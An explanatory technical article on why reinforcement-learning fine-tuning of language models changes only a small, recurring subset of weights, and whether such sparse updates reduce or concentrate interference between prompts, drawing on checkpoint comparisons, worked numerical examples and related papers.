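# Sparse weight updates in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and interference between prompts

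## What sparse updates and interference between prompts are

Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, when the model can already write fluent text. Developers have the model attempt tasks such as mathematics problems, score the attempts, and adjust its weights to make the better attempts more likely. The weights are the billions of stored numbers that determine how the model predicts what comes next in a text. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL and found that only 5 to 30 percent of the weights had changed. Separate runs from the same starting model tended to change many of the same weights.

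A model uses the same weights for all prompts, the questions and instructions it receives. An adjustment that helps with one prompt can therefore make the model worse at another, which researchers call interference. Changing only a few weights might limit the damage, but it could also increase it if many prompts depend on those weights.

### Weights, gradients and GRPO

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training shifts those probabilities by changing the model's weights. The gradient of a quantity that depends on the weights, such as the probability of a correct answer, has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the quantity rises as that weight rises. A small step along the gradient increases the quantity. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and an optimizer, usually Adam, rescales the entries first, so the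 actual change to the weights may not point exactly along the gradient.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply the answers and train the model to reproduce them, token by token. In RL, the model writes its own answers and is trained using a reward that measures how good each one was. The training is on-policy if the answers come from the current version of the model. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running unit tests on code.

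The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) call it the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers. The program gives each answer a reward, then computes its score by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers the probability of answers with negative scores. GRPO limits how much any one update can gain from shifting a token's probability.

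Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every score is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update. A prompt that the model has just solved eight times out of eight therefore contributes nothing in that step to offset any harm from the other prompts' updates.

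### Update sparsity

Write θ⁰ for the weights before fine-tuning, θ¹ for the weights after it, and n for their number. Mukherjee and colleagues define

update sparsity = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n

where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. A sparsity of 0.8 means that 80 percent of the weights kept their stored value. The other 20 percent form the run's subnetwork.

A sparse update leaves most weights unchanged. Nearly all of these weights are non-zero, so they still contribute to every answer. This differs from a sparse model, in which most weights are zero and drop out of the computation.

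Developers usually run and store models in BF16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring BF16 values near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart, so a change smaller than about |w|/256 is lost to rounding (Gao and Gao, 2026, *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*). The optimizer therefore updates master weights, a 32-bit copy in which small changes add up until they change the rounded BF16 value. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) introduced this practice with an older 16-bit format.

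A weight can keep its stored value while its master copy moves, and the number of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 10⁻⁵. BF16 values near 0.001 are closer together than that, so a weight of that size can move to the next BF16 value and still count as unchanged. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and adds a limit on relative change. Miahi and Belilovsky use no tolerance, but they compare consecutive training steps rather than the start and end of a run, which gives much higher sparsity. Sparsity percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

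The overlap between two runs is the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed. It is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. If run 1 changed a random 10 percent of the weights and run 2 changed a random 30 percent, run 2 would be expected to change 30 percent of the weights that run 1 changed, and run 1 would be expected to change 10 percent of the weights that run 2 changed. Only overlap above these levels suggests that something in the model leads different runs to change the same weights.

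### Interference and gradient conflict

Let p(B) be the chance that the model answers prompt B correctly, and g(B) the gradient of that chance. Let u be the update made for some other prompt A, written as a list of changes to the weights. If u is small, then

change in p(B) ≈ g(B)·u = g₁(B)u₁ + g₂(B)u₂ + … + gₙ(B)uₙ

This sum is the inner product of the two lists. If it is negative, training on A has made the model worse at B. A weight contributes only if the update changed it and B's success depends on it. A sparse update removes most of the terms from the sum, but the size of the remaining terms cannot be inferred from how many were removed.

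In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) consider the case where u is a small step along A's own gradient. The change in p(B) is then proportional to g(A)·g(B), and they define two prompts as interfering negatively when this product is below zero. At the same learning rate, a step for B then hurts A as much as a step for A hurts B. This symmetry can fail in real training because Adam and rounding both change the update's direction. It is safer to use "interference" for the measured change in performance and to treat the inner product as a prediction of it.

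Dividing the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients gives their cosine,

cos(A, B) = g(A)·g(B) / (‖g(A)‖ ‖g(B)‖)

which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles, or orthogonal) to 1. A negative cosine is a gradient conflict. The idea became prominent in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, through Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. Their remedy, gradient surgery, checks the cosine for each pair of tasks and, if it is negative, subtracts from each gradient the component that points against the other.

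Yu and colleagues expected conflict between two tasks' gradients to cause harm when one gradient is much larger than the other and the curvature is high, meaning that the slope changes quickly along the step. The step then mostly follows the larger gradient, improving that task less than its initial slope implies and worsening the other task more than its slope implies. They thought conflict alone was not harmful, because a step along the average gradient still improves average performance.

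Curvature also limits the first-order forecast. Ding and colleagues write the full effect of later training on an earlier task in terms of its loss, the quantity that training lowers, so that a rise means harm:

change in loss = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the earlier task's loss, δ is the total change in the weights during the later training, and H is a matrix of that loss's second derivatives, averaged along the change. If training on the earlier task had nearly converged, g is close to zero and the curvature term can dominate. A small change in a sharply curved direction then raises the earlier task's loss in a way that comparing gradients at the starting point would not reveal.

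Pass@k, one measure of performance, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single prompt with success chance p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a problem that the model solves one time in ten has a pass@1 of 0.10 and a pass@10 of about 0.65. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted the measure from earlier work and gave the standard estimate, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of answers drawn, c is the number that are correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Its model, Codex, solved 28.8 percent of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2 percent with a hundred. An update can raise pass@1 on a set of problems and lower pass@100, or the reverse, so a report of interference has to state k.

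### Prompts, tasks and earlier abilities

Most experiments report average scores, which make interference between prompts hard to see. If training leads a model to solve 12 new problems in a 100-problem test set but fail 10 that it used to solve, its score rises by two points. A task's gradient is also an average, the mean of its prompts' gradients, so the inner product of two tasks' gradients is the mean of the inner products over all pairs of prompts, one from each task. This mean can be zero because the prompts in one task don't affect those in the other, or because strong help between some pairs cancels strong harm between others.

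Another difference between tasks and prompts is that two tasks may have separate rewards that favour different behaviour, such as terse answers in one and long answers in the other. Prompts from one mathematics dataset all have the same objective, a correct answer, and conflict only because they share one set of weights.

Damage to abilities the model had before fine-tuning, often called forgetting, is a separate kind of interference. The training run may contain no prompts that exercise those abilities, in which case no gradient restores them. Mukherjee and colleagues are discussing forgetting when they suggest that RL preserves pretrained abilities better than SFT, possibly because it changes far fewer weights. Most other evidence on sparsity concerns whole tasks. Results for tasks or earlier abilities may also hold for individual prompts, but that has to be measured.

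### The separation view and the concentration view

On the separation view, sparse updates limit interference because different prompts change different weights, or change so few that they rarely change the same ones. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) states this view most clearly, though about tasks rather than prompts. It argues that RL on one task disturbs others so little because the updates are small, sparse and nearly orthogonal. The argument relies on the mathematical fact that sparse vectors in a very high-dimensional space are orthogonal with high probability.

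Sparse random vectors with many dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal, but this is weaker evidence against interference between prompts than it seems. If two updates each change a randomly chosen fifth of the weights, they overlap on about 4 percent of them, or 280 million weights in a model with seven billion. If the updates are still orthogonal, the products of their changes to the shared weights must sum to zero. That can happen even when the updates conflict on some weights and reinforce each other on others.

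The concentration view starts from those shared weights and holds that sparsity gathers the conflicts between prompts in a few sensitive weights, where a small change shifts the model's output probabilities a lot. No single paper sets out the whole view, which draws on related work. *Recon* (2023) reported that gradient surgery reduced the number of conflicts only slightly and sometimes increased it, and proposed instead to find the shared parameters that cause most of the conflict and give each task its own copy. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), which studied a planning model rather than a language model, found most of the gradient conflict in the one component that every task had to pass through. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues merge separately trained RLVR models and treat overlaps between two updates as conflicts to resolve in favour of the more sensitive weights. They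 also interpret near-orthogonality as a sign of fragility, whereas Zhu and colleagues interpret it as protection.

The two views lead to different expectations:

| | Separation view | Concentration view |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of changed weights | Low, close to chance | Above chance, most of all among sensitive weights |
| Direction of updates | Near-zero cosine, in single parts of the model as well as overall | Possibly near-zero cosine overall, with opposed changes on some shared weights |
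| Damage | Small, and smaller still as updates get sparser | Uneven and sometimes severe; undoing the changes to a few weights repairs much of it |

A near-zero cosine over the whole model is among the easiest things to measure, but it is consistent with both columns, so it can't be used to tell them apart. High overlap can't either, because two prompts that push a shared weight in the same direction help each other. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in SFT on several kinds of instruction, most shared parameters received gradients of the same sign from the different tasks, and only a small fraction received both signs. Experiments that freeze or restore a chosen set of weights and check whether the damage goes away provide stronger evidence.

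Two training runs can interfere even if they change none of the same weights, because a prompt's answer depends on many more weights than training on that prompt changes. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step of GRPO training, even though very few stored values changed. One run can therefore alter weights that the other run's prompts use but that the other run left unchanged, so low overlap would not establish the separation view.

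## A five-weight example of how a sparse update helps or harms other prompts

Take a model with only five weights and two prompts, A and B. Each prompt has an objective that training should raise, say its chance of a correct answer in percentage points. At the current weights, the gradients of the two objectives are

g(A) = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1)

g(B) = (−2, 1, 1, 1, 1)

Raising weight one helps A and hurts B, while raising any of the other four helps both. The inner product of the gradients for A and B is −4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, so they are orthogonal. With a step size of 0.1, a full gradient step for A moves the weights by (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which raises A by 0.8 and leaves B unchanged. The example treats both objectives as linear in the weights until it adds curvature, so these first-order predictions are exact.

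### Keeping some weights and freezing the rest

A mask is a choice of which weights an update may change. If the mask keeps the set S, the effect of A's step on B is the inner product restricted to that set:

change in B = 0.1 × (sum of gᵢ(A)gᵢ(B) over the weights i in S)

Weight one contributes −0.4 to this sum and each of the others contributes +0.1.

| Weights changed | Update sparsity | Change in A | Change in B |
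|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Two | 80% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| One and two | 60% | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Two and three | 60% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Two to five | 20% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| All five | 0% | +0.8 | 0 |

The first two rows are equally sparse, but one harms B and the other helps it. Changing only weight one raises A by 0.4 and lowers B by 0.4, while changing the other four weights raises both by 0.4. The cosine between the two gradients is −1 on weight one and +1 on the other four, so gradients that are orthogonal overall can be exactly opposed on some weights and exactly aligned on the rest.

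A random mask that keeps one of the five weights changes B by −0.4 one time in five and by +0.1 otherwise, which averages to zero. More generally, a random mask that keeps a tenth of the weights produces, on average, a tenth of the full step's interference and a tenth of A's gain. The expected harm for a given amount of learning is therefore unchanged, so the smaller interference doesn't support the separation view.

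By contrast, selecting weights by the size of their gradient entries picks weight one for both prompts in this example. It is the only weight where their gradients have opposite signs, so this is a simple case of the concentration view. But if B's gradient were (2, −1, −1, −1, −1), the same rule would pick the only weight where the signs match, and A's step would raise B by 0.4.

So findings that sparse training reduces conflict are specific to the masks and tasks studied. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning*, trained vision models on several tasks at once, updating only the largest incoming weights of each neuron. They found fewer gradient conflicts between tasks, particularly late in training, and explained this by treating the mask as a projection that better aligns conflicting gradients. A projection can do that, but it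 can also worsen alignment, as when projecting the two gradients above onto weight one changes their cosine from 0 to −1.

Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, compared two ways of choosing which weights to train. Their method, TaLoS, trains only the weights with the lowest diagonal Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in each weight. An earlier sparse method, LoTA, selects weights that matter to the particular task. They fine-tuned a model separately on each of several classification tasks, then added all the weight changes to the base model. For a small image model, CLIP ViT-B/32, the combined model kept 90.7 percent of the separate models' accuracy with TaLoS and 74.4 percent with LoTA. For a language model, T5-Base, the figures were 95.9 and 92.3 percent.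 The choice of weights mattered for both models, but much less for the language model. The training was supervised and covered whole tasks.

### Updates that share no weights

Now give B an update of its own that changes only weights two to five, perhaps because a mask froze weight one or because rounding erased the change there. A's update changes only weight one:

u(A) = (0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0)

u(B) = (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)

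The two updates change disjoint sets of weights, so they are exactly orthogonal. A's update still lowers B's objective by 0.4, because that objective depends on weight one whether or not B's own training changes it. But B's update raises A's objective by 0.4.

After both updates, the weights have moved by (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which equals the full step for A. A has gained 0.8. B gained 0.4 from its own update and lost 0.4 from A's, for a net change of zero. A measure of overlap would still have given these two updates the best possible score.

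The last section's first-order forecast, g(B)·u(A), implies that in general an update for A leaves B unchanged if B's gradient is zero on every weight the update changes. It doesn't matter which weights B's own update changed. Disjoint updates would guarantee no effect on B only if B's training had changed every weight on which B's gradient is non-zero. Real training changes far fewer weights, as the last section showed.

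The forecast can also be zero because its terms cancel, as they do in the full step for A, but changing the optimizer can undo the cancellation. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, however large its gradient entry is, so A's update would be roughly (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). B would then gain 0.2, even though the gradients are the same. An optimizer that enlarged the step on weight one would have hurt B instead.

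The same rule appears in research on task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned weights and base weights. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) assume that the model's output is close to linear in small weight changes. They prove that one task's vector leaves a second task undisturbed if and only if the vector's inner product with the output's gradient is zero for every input of the second task. They also prove that this condition holds if the two tasks rely on separate internal features, but describe such separation as an ideal that pre-trained models rarely meet.

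Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give experimental evidence in *PACT* that a task can depend on weights its own training hardly changed. They looked for such weights in ViT-B/16, an image classifier, fine-tuned separately on different datasets. For a model trained to recognise cars, they took the 30 percent of weights in each layer that had changed least. Of these, they selected the 30 percent to which the task's loss was most sensitive. They then kept only the weights that training on a second dataset, of scenes, had changed disproportionately. This left less than 2 percent of the model's weights.

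Resetting these weights to their pre-trained values barely changed car accuracy, which went from 86.5 to 86.6 percent, so the task did not need the changes that car training had made to them. Shi and colleagues then multiplied the scene model's changes to the same weights by 30 and applied them, and car accuracy fell to 5.0 percent. Doing the same with an equally large random set of weights left it at 70.6 percent.

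Magnifying an update 30-fold is a stress test that doesn't occur in training. At normal strength, adding the car and scene updates together lowered car accuracy to 78.6 percent, and restoring the selected weights raised it only to 79.4 percent, recovering about a tenth of the loss. For a pair of traffic-sign and handwritten-digit tasks, the same repair recovered nearly a quarter of the loss in traffic-sign accuracy. This hidden dependence therefore accounts for some of the damage in both pairs, but not most of it. The experiment compares whole tasks in vision models, so it doesn't show how large the effect is between prompts in RL.

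### Curvature

A linear objective has no optimum, but a real objective might. At an optimum, the gradient is zero on every weight, so the first-order rule predicts that no small update will do any harm.

Suppose that training has brought A to its optimum and now moves on to B. Let A's curvatures on the five weights be (100, 1, 1, 1, 1), meaning that moving a weight with curvature h by a distance δ lowers A's objective by ½hδ². A displacement of 0.1 on weight one costs A

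½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5

Spreading the displacement evenly over the other four weights gives (0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), which also has length 0.1. It costs

4 × ½ × 1 × 0.05² = 0.005

The update that changes one weight harms A a hundred times as much as the one that changes four. Sparsity isn't the cause, because moving weight two alone by 0.1 also harms A by 0.005. Reversing any of these displacements doesn't change the harm, since δ is squared. Near an optimum of this kind, training on other prompts can harm A or leave it unchanged, but can't improve it.

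The length of an update and the largest curvature set an upper limit on the damage, here ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The displacement on weight one reaches this limit, and the other two do a hundredth as much damage. A displacement of the same length in a random direction would do about 0.1 of damage on average, because the mean curvature is 20.8. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) similarly argues that in large networks the limit is likely to be loose and the whole range of curvatures matters more than the largest one.

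The example gives each weight its own curvature, but in a real network the effect of moving one weight depends on the values of the others. Suppose A's objective falls by ½(δ₁ + δ₂)² when two weights move by δ₁ and δ₂. Raising either weight by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.005. Raising both by 0.1 lowers it by 0.02, and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Two updates that change different weights, each nearly harmless alone, can therefore do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. A score computed for each weight separately, such as the diagonal Fisher, doesn't account for this interaction.

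Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, works out exactly when an update is harmless for a model whose internal features stay fixed while training adjusts a linear output layer under squared error. If the old task is at its optimum, an update leaves its loss unchanged if and only if the displacement lies entirely in directions where the old task's curvature is zero. With a single output, each example adds at most one direction of non-zero curvature, so a thousand examples leave almost all directions free in a layer with a million weights. This supports the separation view as far as capacity goes, but it doesn't establish whether training uses those free directions. Störk also shows that training cannot reach the new task's optimum without harming the old task if the two tasks need different values along a direction they both use.

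Slope and curvature can also have opposite effects. Suppose a prompt isn't yet at its optimum, and increasing one weight by δ changes its objective by 2δ − 50δ². Increasing the weight by 0.02 raises the objective by 0.02. Increasing it by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.3, even though the objective would rise by 0.2 based on the slope alone. In general, according to *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026), an update that seems helpful based on the slope is harmful when the curvature term, averaged along the path, exceeds the first-order gain. High curvature at one point on the path isn't enough to establish this.

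### What an experiment has to measure

Predicting how A's update affects B requires B's gradient on the weights that A changed, the size and sign of each change, and B's curvature along the combined displacement. None of these can be determined from the number of changed weights or from the overlap between A's changed weights and B's.

Neither the slope nor the curvature can safely be left out. For a small convolutional image network, *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) attributes 57 percent of the damage to slope when forgetting was slow, and 77 percent to curvature when it was fast. In the fast setting, the measured curvature term had a correlation of 0.73 with forgetting. A shortcut, which used the length of the product of the old task's curvature at the current weights and the new task's gradient, had a correlation of only 0.19. The paper suggests that the curvature may have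 changed quickly along the path. For language models trained by RL, Ding and colleagues derive the same two terms but leave measuring their sizes to future work.

Overlap is easier to measure but is only a rough guide to an update's predicted effect, as Sasaki and Sato (2026) show in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and also produces sparse updates. Sasaki and Sato took the mean gradient for each of two tasks and measured the overlap between their largest 1 percent of entries. They also measured the inner product of one task's update direction with the other task's mean gradient, which is the first-order rule averaged over a task. On the small language model GPT-2 Small, the overlap between a helpfulness task and a harmlessness task was 18.9 percent, and the inner product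 was 0.258. Replacing harmlessness with a broader preference dataset raised the overlap by a third, to 25.2 percent, and the inner product more than sevenfold, to 1.91.

Their main result is that DPO reduces this inner product by 11 to 35 times compared with SFT. Part of that reduction may only reflect gradient scale, because they don't divide by the length of the second task's gradient, and DPO's gradients include a scaling constant that SFT's lack. The inner products they list are also all positive, which by the first-order rule would mean that training on one task helps the other. Yet when they added the updates for both tasks to GPT-2 Medium, the combined model did worse on each task than the model trained on that task alone, though the drop was smaller under DPO than under SFT. Either the listed values are magnitudes without their signs, or the prediction from the starting weights had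 the wrong sign.

The harm may also be concentrated in a way that ranking individual weights would not reveal. *When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) breaks each layer's update into independent patterns of change, each of which can involve many weights. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the top tenth of these patterns accounted for 63.5 percent of the interference between tasks. A mask that freezes or restores individual weights can only approximate one of these patterns.

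## The checkpoint comparisons that found a small, recurring set of changed weights

Developers who release a language model often publish its earlier checkpoints too, so anyone can subtract one set of weights from another. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for ten pairs of public models from before and after RL fine-tuning. They then did their own training runs to find out whether the changed weights were sufficient by themselves, whether a different run would change the same weights, and why so many weights kept their values.

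The comparisons use "RL" broadly. Only four of the ten checkpoint pairs come from on-policy training. The other six come from DPO or its relatives KTO, ORPO and SimPO, which learn from a fixed collection of answers marked as better or worse.

### How many weights changed

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, RL left between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of each model's weights unchanged. Among the four on-policy models, the unchanged share was 68.5 percent for DeepSeekMath, trained with GRPO; 77.0 percent for a 7-billion-weight model trained with PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps; 80.8 percent for a model trained with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO adapts; and 86.0 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL. SFT left only 6 to 15 percent of weights unchanged. All these runs could change every weight, and nothing in the training rewarded sparsity.

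Some of the figures depend heavily on the tolerance. At 10⁻⁸, which is close to an exact comparison, sparsity drops from 96.0 to 71.8 percent for the sparsest model and from 80.8 to 52.5 percent for the PPO model, but hardly changes for DeepSeekMath. Another ORPO model, which Mukherjee and colleagues list only in an appendix, is 53.2 percent sparse even with the looser tolerance.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted a weight as unchanged only if its BF16 value was identical. They found that RL left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for SFT. This is strong evidence that RL changes fewer weights than SFT, but weaker evidence that it changes only a small subnetwork, since at the low end of that range RL changed nearly two thirds of the weights.

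### Sparse updates and low-rank updates

The changes were spread across the layers. In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, one trained with DPO and one with PRIME, the updates were about equally sparse in nearly every weight matrix. The exception was the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale signals between layers and hardly changed. This rules out the simplest form of separation, in which RL leaves whole layers unchanged and other abilities are safe there.

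An update's sparsity depends on how many entries of a matrix changed, while its rank is the number of independent directions in the change. A sparse update can still have high rank. For example, in a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, adding 0.01 only along the diagonal leaves 99.9 percent of the entries unchanged, yet the change has rank 1,000, the maximum. Adding 0.01 to every entry changes all million of them, but that change has rank 1 because all its rows are the same. LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune with less memory, forces updates to have low rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that full RL fine-tuning instead produced updates of nearly full rank, averaging 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum in four models.

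A matrix of pure noise also has nearly full rank, as Altaf (2026) points out in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, so the nearly full rank of RL updates doesn't show that RL acts on almost everything a matrix can represent. Altaf counted the directions at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest one. The count was 99.6 percent of the maximum for noise and 97 percent for an SFT update to a small Qwen model.

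A different measure, stable rank, divides the total squared size of an update by the squared size of its strongest direction, so weak directions count for little. The SFT update had a few strong directions and many weak ones, and its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. For the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, the simple count gave 92 percent of the maximum, but only 3 percent of the directions were stronger than rounding alone could have produced.

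So a nearly full rank is weak evidence about an update's effects. A few strong directions could still cause most of the harm to other prompts, as *When Muon Meets Task Interference* found for interference between tasks.

### Training the subnetwork alone

Mukherjee and colleagues next asked whether the unchanged weights mattered during training. They fine-tuned a model in full and recorded which weights had changed. Then they repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero on every weight outside the recorded subnetwork. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME.

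With DPO, 94.0 percent of the weights in the retrained model matched those in the fully trained one, and with PRIME, 90.5 percent did. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, all the weights matched with both methods.

These percentages overstate how closely the two runs agree, because they include the frozen weights. Those match by construction, since the mask freezes exactly the weights that full training left unchanged. If the full DPO run left 81.4 percent of its weights unchanged, as the public DPO model of the same family did, then 12.6 of the 94.0 percentage points come from the subnetwork, so about two thirds of the trained weights ended at the same value in both runs. The perfect match at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is even weaker evidence, because neighbouring BF16 values around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, and many of the changes made by training would also count as matches at that tolerance.

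The scores are better evidence that freezing the other weights did no damage. Average accuracy over five reasoning tests was 41.9 percent for the DPO subnetwork and 40.3 percent for full training. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the PRIME subnetwork solved 72.2 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for full training. The largest gain was on the hardest problems, from 40.3 to 45.5 percent.

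The net gain of 12 problems on MATH500 doesn't establish whether interference decreased. Only the per-problem results could show how many problems were lost, and with one run of each kind, the gain could also be luck.

The design lacks one control, a random mask of the same size. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues included one in a similar experiment, though with a much larger mask. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model with RL while updating only 74 percent of the weights in its linear layers, which they selected using only the base model's weights. After 320 steps, the average score on four mathematics tests was 57.4 percent for full training, 56.2 for the selected mask and 55.3 for a random mask of equal size. After 500 steps, the scores were 58.6, 58.4 and 56.9. Selecting the weights seems to have helped, but the random mask still scored within about two points of full training. The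 subnetwork result needs the same comparison with a random mask covering a fifth of the weights, which this experiment did not test.

### Overlap between runs

The finding that matters most for interference is that separate runs changed many of the same weights. Write I₁ and I₂ for the sets of weights that two runs changed. The overlap seen from run 1 is

overlap₁ = |I₁ ∩ I₂| / |I₁|

and the overlap seen from run 2 divides by |I₂| instead. The chance level for overlap₁ is, as before, the share of all weights that run 2 changed. The ratio of overlap to chance is the same from either side.

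Mukherjee and colleagues made three comparisons. In the first, two DPO runs from the same 8-billion-weight model, Tulu 3, differed only in their random seed. In the second, one run used Tulu's general preference data and the other used pairs of correct and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The third, which they call a stress test, used a different starting model from the first two and compared a DPO run with the public PRIME model, which differed in seed, data and algorithm.

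| What differed | Overlap from run 1 (chance) | Overlap from run 2 (chance) | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) | 1.65 |
| Data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) | 1.83 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) | 2.57 |

The ratios rise down the table even though the runs have less and less in common, partly because the pairs have different maximum ratios. Two runs that each change 36.7 percent of the weights can't exceed a ratio of 2.7 even if they change exactly the same weights, while the third pair could have reached 4.3. It is fairer to compare how far each pair got from chance towards the most overlap possible given the number of weights its runs changed. The pair with a new seed got 38 percent of the way, the pair with new data 48 percent, and the pair with everything new 47 percent.

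Those numbers still shouldn't be ranked, because the sparser runs probably changed mainly the weights that are easiest to change, which raises agreement. But they do show that switching from general preferences to mathematics did not shift the updates to a different part of the model. Runs on different data agreed at least as well as two runs on identical data with different seeds.

The overlap in all three pairs is well above chance, which counts against the separation view, at least for whole datasets. The second pair shares 9.8 percent of all weights, or about 780 million.

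Two of these comparisons involve only DPO, but the result also holds for RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five public models trained by RLVR from one base, on mathematics, code or a mixture. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights that both changed by the number that either changed. In one middle layer, this ratio was between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The updates were spread evenly across matrices, but within each matrix the changed weights formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

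#### What the overlap does and doesn't imply

The concentration view depends on different prompts pushing on the same weights. The recurring overlap is evidence of something similar at the level of datasets, but it doesn't show that the updates conflict, because the measure ignores whether the shared weights rose or fell.

The chance level for overlap assumes that every weight is equally likely to change. If some weights change easily whatever the training data, overlap will exceed chance even between runs on unrelated tasks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found such a tendency in small weights, which RL changed more often than chance. A smaller update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight.

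Altaf's experiment with scrambled preferences supports the same conclusion. Altaf trained a small Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then trained it again after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them, which left no net preference to learn. On unseen pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65 percent of the time and the second 51 percent, which is chance. Yet the agreement between the two updates' strongest directions was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two ordinary runs with different seeds. Random updates score 0.02 to 0.04 on this measure, which also ignores sign. Both runs saw the same prompts and answers, so the text may still have influenced the updates' directions, but what the model learned about preferences had almost no influence.

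Another experiment by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues shows that overlap depends closely on the particular weights used to represent a model. In two layers of a Qwen model, they rotated some of the attention matrices so that the rotations cancelled and the model's outputs stayed exactly the same. In one of those layers, they also reordered the attention heads. After RL, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry steers the updates.

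A rotation of this kind leaves the inner product of any two gradients unchanged, so for a plain gradient step it does not change the predicted effect of one prompt on another. Measured overlap with the original model would still fall from high to chance, because overlap is computed from individual weights, while interference depends on their combined effect.

Finally, the evidence so far leans against the concentration view's claim that the contested weights are sensitive ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used "principal" weights, the entries that are largest after a matrix has been reduced to its strongest directions, as a proxy for high curvature. They found that RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict. The diagonal Fisher measures sensitivity more directly than this proxy does.

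### What makes the updates sparse

Mukherjee and colleagues tested several explanations for the sparsity. One was the KL penalty used in many RL methods, which could keep weights in place by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of the starting model. GRPO training on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model gave 69.8 percent sparsity with the penalty and 68.8 percent without it. Gradient clipping, which caps the length of an update, also made little difference.

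As training continued, sparsity fell gradually across 21 saved checkpoints of the PRIME run, then levelled off near 80 percent. About 7 percent of the weights changed between one checkpoint and the next. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps, over 20 times as long as PRIME, and 86 percent of its weights were still unchanged.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because R1-Zero is a far larger model and larger models in the same family tend to be sparser. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also examined models derived from one small base model. The one trained for more than 3,000 steps on mixed data had 38.4 percent of its weights unchanged, compared with 45.5 to 53.8 percent for three others trained on mathematics or code alone. The breadth of the data may account for some of that difference, but it would be rash to assume that sparsity generally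 settles at 80 percent.

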